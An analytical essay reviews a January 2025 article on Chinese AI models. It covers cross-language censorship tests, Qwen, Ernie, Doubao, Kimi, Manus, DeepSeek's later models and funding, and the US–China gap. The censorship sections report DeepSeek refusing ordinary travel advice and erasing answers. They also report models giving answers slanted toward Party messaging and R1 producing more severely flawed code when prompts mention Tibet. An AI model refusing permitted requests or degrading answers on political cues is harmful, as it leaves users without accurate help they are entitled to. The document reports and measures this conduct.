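Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, found that the chatbot's answers varied by language. When asked in English whether Taiwan was part of China, the chatbot gave Beijing's position, but when asked in Chinese, it displayed a similar answer and then erased it. Some of the differences probably had little to do with censorship. For example, the chatbot called the islets of Dokdo disputed when asked in English and Korean territory when asked in Korean, which may reflect what people write in each language.

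Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, found the opposite in its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which is carried by the refugee-information site ecoi.net. The group tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, from accounts set to New York. Questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same answers as questions in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused to answer more often than the other two, which gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. When the group asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, the whole list disappeared when it reached "Liu".

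Three other tests give figures for both languages. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, reports how four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. DeepSeek's V3.2 switched to Beijing's messages in about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics, even when asked about a country like Estonia. The table also includes CAISI's figures for V3.1, taken from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

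| Test | Measure | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEIAS, V3.2 | Answers that switch to Beijing's messages, ten most sensitive topics | 35% | 75% |
| CAISI, V3.1 | Answers that match misleading Party talking points | 5% | 12% |
| *Longitudinal Monitoring*, DeepSeek | Refusals on social issues | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| *Bilingual Bias*, R1 | Score on Taiwan's sovereignty | 0 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |

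The language of a question probably matters least on subjects that are especially important to Beijing, because the models already follow the official line on those in every language. Consistent with this, CEIAS found that asking its four models in Mandarin raised the failure rate from 71% to 95% on countries' Taiwan policies, but from 23% to 65% on their treatment of political opposition. However, CEIAS used an AI model to score the answers and asked each question only once in each language. The monitoring study counted refusals, so it would have missed a change in the slant of the answers.

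Pan and Xu found that all the models, including the American ones, refused more often in Chinese, but that a model's country of origin made a bigger difference than language did. Fortune (2026) reported on research suggesting that China's controls on information also affect models built elsewhere, through the Chinese text in their training data, so American models aren't a perfectly neutral basis for comparison.

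### Censorship and adoption abroad

In 2023 Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, predicted that censorship would make Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT", according to ChinaFile. R1 proved him wrong in mathematics and programming, and people began to debate whether foreigners would use a censored model.

Many people use DeepSeek's models despite the censorship. CAISI found that downloads of the models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses want a model to handle questions like "where is my order?", which are far more common than questions about Tiananmen. Several governments have banned DeepSeek from official devices, mostly because it stores users' data in China rather than because of censorship. Some users argue that American companies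 restrict their chatbots too. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, calls that a false equivalence, because people can openly debate American companies' restrictions but can't appeal against the Chinese state's.

Wang also argues that censorship can damage answers that have nothing to do with politics, and there is some evidence for this. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. CEIAS cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. They also found that politically sensitive details, such as a mention that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%.

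Open weights let foreign companies retrain a model, and within weeks the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it said was free of political censorship. But *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. The download figures show that censorship hasn't stopped adoption, but they don't measure how many companies stayed away because of it. Franzen is probably right about a shop's customer-service bot, but a newsroom or a foreign ministry has much more reason to worry, since its staff may not notice when an answer about Estonia turns into a statement of Chinese policy.

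## The other Chinese models in Soo's article and what became of them

Soo called DeepSeek "just one of many Chinese companies working on AI" and gave most of her article to four others. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were already among China's largest internet companies, and the fourth, Moonshot AI, was a startup. Startups, including two she left out, have made most of the news since January 2025, though her choice looked sensible at the time.

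### Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1M

Soo described Qwen2.5-1M as Alibaba's "open-source AI series". It was a small branch of the Qwen2.5 family, designed for very long inputs. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists three models. Two, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, have open weights. Customers could use the third, Qwen2.5-Turbo, only through Alibaba's own service, so "open-source" fits only the first two.

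The "1M" stands for a million tokens of input, about eight times what the ordinary Qwen2.5 models could accept. Alibaba's researchers trained the open models in stages on longer and longer passages, from 4,096 tokens up to 262,144. To reach a million without further training, they divided the input into chunks and renumbered the tokens' positions so that the distance between any two tokens never exceeded the largest used in training.

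Soo's unsourced statement that the models handle very long questions "easily" is too strong. At the end of the staged training, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on RULER, a set of tests for long texts, fell from 95.6 on 4,000-token inputs to 87.6 on 128,000-token inputs. Both open models could find a number hidden in a million tokens of filler with few errors, but that is much easier than understanding a document of that length. Long inputs are also slow to process. At a million tokens, attention, the step that compares each token with the others, can take over 90% of a model's processing time. Alibaba's engineers made the reading stage three to seven times faster, partly by skipping most of the comparisons.

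She also wrote that the models were getting better at reasoning, dialogue and code. Yang and colleagues make the more modest claim that training for long inputs did not harm performance on short ones.

Qwen2.5-1M wasn't Alibaba's strongest model either. The company announced its flagship, Qwen2.5-Max, on 29 January, the day after Soo's article came out.

### Baidu's Ernie Bot

Whether Ernie Bot was the first chatbot available to the Chinese public depends on what "available" means, so it would be safer to call it one of the first that Chinese regulators cleared for general release. Fudan University in Shanghai put a chatbot called MOSS online in February 2023, six months before Baidu fully released Ernie Bot, though heavy traffic brought MOSS down within hours. Baidu had offered Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023, and Baichuan and Zhipu released their models on the same day as Baidu's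 full release.

The entry's bigger weakness is its age. Baidu had launched Ernie 4.0 in October 2023, and GPT-4, which Baidu claimed it rivaled, came out in March of that year. Readers could learn very little from the comparison about where Baidu stood in January 2025, when the other three companies had all just released something new.

Baidu released Ernie 4.5 and a reasoning model called X1 in March 2025 and made its chatbot free. In June it published the weights of the Ernie 4.5 models, although its founder, Robin Li, had long argued for keeping models closed. Baidu doesn't seem to have regained its early position. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, lists Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance, but not Baidu, as Chinese companies that have challenged DeepSeek's lead.

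### ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro

ByteDance released Doubao 1.5 Pro on 22 January 2025. Soo reported ByteDance's claim that the model beat "ChatGPT-4o" at retaining knowledge, coding, reasoning and Chinese. OpenAI had already released a better model than GPT-4o, called o1, in December 2024.

The "highly optimized architecture" in her article was a mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek used for V3. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Doubao-1.5-pro Model with 50% Gross Margin* reports ByteDance's claim that Doubao-1.5-pro performed as well as a dense model with seven times as many active parameters, compared with about three times for a typical mixture-of-experts model. These are ByteDance's own estimates, and outsiders couldn't examine the design because the company kept the weights closed. Xiao's *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing* cites unnamed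 sources for the 50% margin. If that figure is right, ByteDance wasn't selling at a loss to win customers.

Two efficient Chinese models appeared within three days, which made DeepSeek look less like an exception. This supports Soo's main point better than anything she wrote about users or features. ByteDance has kept making similar claims. In February 2026, it announced Doubao-Seed-2.0, which it said was comparable to the industry's leading models at about a tenth of the price per token (TechNode, 2026).

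### Moonshot's Kimi k1.5

Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day as R1. Soo wrote that Moonshot said the model "matches or outperforms" o1, and also that it outperforms o1 in mathematics, coding and understanding text and images together. The first claim is closer to what Moonshot's researchers wrote in their paper.

| Test | Kimi k1.5 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.5 | 74.4 |
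| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 94 | 94 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 62.5 | 67.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 70.0 | 77.3 |

In these results, Kimi beat o1 in mathematics, tied it on one coding test and lost on the other, and had mixed results on the image tests. The lead in mathematics is doubtful, because DeepSeek's researchers, using a later set of OpenAI's results, reported a score of 79.2% for o1 on the same AIME problems, slightly above Kimi's.

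R1 got nearly all the attention, probably in part because people could download it. Moonshot did not release k1.5's weights, but began releasing its main models openly with Kimi K2 in July 2025.

### The state's money and the 2030 goal

Soo's figure for the new investment fund is right. The fund's registered capital was just over 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), but investors in Chinese funds usually pay in such sums over several years, so this was more a commitment than money ready to spend. It was also less than 2% of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had just announced plans to invest in the US.

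The goal of leading the world by 2030 comes from a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. Under the plan, China would match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Soo's sentence makes this government goal sound like one the companies share. Some may, but a company can release a good model without having that goal.

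### The companies she left out

Soo didn't mention the internet company Tencent or three startups that were already training their own large models: Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025), a similar survey published in Fortune the same day, overlapped with Soo's article only on Alibaba. It covered Tencent's software for making 3D objects for video games and MiniMax, which had released an open model with 456 billion parameters two weeks earlier and claimed it beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on some tests.

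Lim quoted analyst Ray Wang of Constellation Research, who called the burst of releases "obviously a psyops" in response to American announcements, chiefly the $500 billion plan. The dates don't fit this explanation well, because President Trump presented the plan on 21 January, after MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released their models. The Lunar New Year holiday, which began the following week, is a simpler explanation for why the releases came so close together.

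### Manus and the Hong Kong listings

In March 2025 the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect drew comparisons with DeepSeek when it previewed Manus, an AI agent that could carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, such as screening résumés or planning a trip. The company said Manus did better than OpenAI's Deep Research on some measures. Early users disagreed about it. Fortune quoted one professor who praised its results and another, Yiran Chen of Duke University, who called it "a half-finished product". Manus was slow, sometimes crashed and made factual mistakes.

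Manus ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the startup had fine-tuned. That makes it poor evidence that China was overtaking the US in building models. But it shows how open weights extended Alibaba's reach, since a startup that had reportedly raised little more than $10 million could adapt Qwen instead of training its own model. Alibaba released the next generation, Qwen3, at the end of April.

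Zhipu and MiniMax were the first of the new startups to go public, listing in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. Both were losing far more than they earned. MiniMax's prospectus showed revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 and a net loss of about $512 million, much of it an accounting charge on its preferred shares. Zhipu's revenue for the whole of 2025 rose 132% to 724 million yuan ($107 million), but its net loss grew 60% to 4.7 billion yuan ($694 million), according to *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, an AP report by Chan and O'Brien (2026). That loss was about 6.5 times Zhipu's revenue, a lower ratio than the year before because revenue grew faster than losses.

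### Kimi K3 and its American users

Moonshot came closest to a second DeepSeek moment when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model took first place for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in the rankings of Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena. In the AP article *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, O'Brien (2026), who had explained DeepSeek for the AP 18 months earlier, compared the excitement with the panic over R1 and quoted the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who thought people were overreacting as they had then.

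K3 was much less of a bargain than R1. Analysts at Bank of America said its price was the highest yet for a Chinese model, at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1 had cost about 1/27 as much as OpenAI's o1. Demand for K3 was still strong, and Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers.

Chan and O'Brien reported estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the week after K3's release, three times as many as the week before. US downloads rose 387%, from fewer than 18,000 to about 86,000, but were still only 9% of the total. These figures don't include developers and businesses that connect to a model through a programming interface, who may matter more. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was moving to Chinese models to save money. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes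 the Firefox browser, switched to K3 for much of his daily work and found it "snappier" than Anthropic's Claude Fable.

The five most popular models that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. The ranking probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because developers who compare prices are especially likely to use OpenRouter, and many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy directly from those companies.

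The Trump administration accused Moonshot of building K3 with "covert" use of Claude Fable. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) described growing concern in Washington as more foreign users adopted Chinese models. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter supporting open models. US policy had also helped the Chinese companies in June, when the administration's export controls took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline for more than two weeks, around the time Zhipu released its GLM-5.2. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told the AP that restricting an American model can "immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor".

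### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The larger model, V4-Pro, is again a mixture of experts. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them (about 3%) for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about three times as much computation as training V3.

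Much of the new work went into handling long inputs, as Alibaba had done with Qwen2.5-1M. Both models accept a million tokens. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, required, and 10% of the memory for keeping track of earlier text. DeepSeek's engineers also removed V3's limit on how many servers each token could be sent to.

DeepSeek's lead at home had shrunk by then. AsiaOne reported that the cheaper V4 Flash had beaten the preview of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship, in several independent tests. The result was embarrassing for the company but suggested that it was improving its methods quickly. DeepSeek released the finished V4 Pro on 13 August and said it would raise the prices of both models.

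Liang's hedge fund had supported DeepSeek from the start, but in June 2026 the company took outside money for the first time. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. A second round followed in October and raised $15 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

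DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the size of its second funding round, but company records allow a rough estimate. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors' partnership holds 17.3% of the company, which is valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). That stake is worth about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion in press reports. So the second round alone was far larger than the national AI fund that Soo had cited as a sign of China's commitment. Some of the money came from the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom, which invested alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

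DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, according to a Reuters report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). The Journal's sources expected the listing early in 2027. A public company has to publish audited accounts, so outsiders would learn far more about DeepSeek's costs than they did from the $5.6 million figure.

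Chips remain the main constraint. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he wanted to train on more Chinese chips and expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a November report in a Chinese financial newspaper that DeepSeek would use Huawei's Ascend chips to train its next model, V5. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and describe plans. If DeepSeek carries them out, V5 will be a much harder test of US export controls than R1 was, because DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips.

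### Has China overtaken the US?

OpenAI had already announced o3 by January 2025, so the US still had the most capable models, despite the worry Soo reported that China "may have overtaken" it.

In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the leading models by three to six months. *DeepSeek-V4* based this estimate on standard reasoning tests, where V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the three-month figure is more doubtful than the six-month one. The estimate covers only reasoning. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests of broad knowledge and did slightly worse than the best closed models on agent tasks.

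The gap doesn't seem to have closed much since R1, which matched o1 in mathematics about six weeks after OpenAI released the full model and four months after the preview. Release dates are a crude measure, because they depend on business decisions as well as ability. Heim cautioned in 2025 that American companies probably had unreleased models as good as R1. The same caution applies here, so the real gap is probably longer than the public one.

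K3 narrowed the gap further in July, at least for some work. On the day of its release, Angelopoulos said it marked a moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. Nine days later, in Chan and O'Brien's article, he said that Chinese models still lagged the American leaders across their full range of abilities. Both statements can be true, since a model can lead in front-end coding and trail in most other things, but the second is the relevant one for Soo's sentence.

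China's claim to lead is much stronger for open models. Krikorian told the AP that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built", and the OpenRouter ranking supports this. A gap of a few months between the best models hardly matters to customers like Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find sales leads. He said that at least 90% of people don't need Anthropic's best models, only "something good enough".
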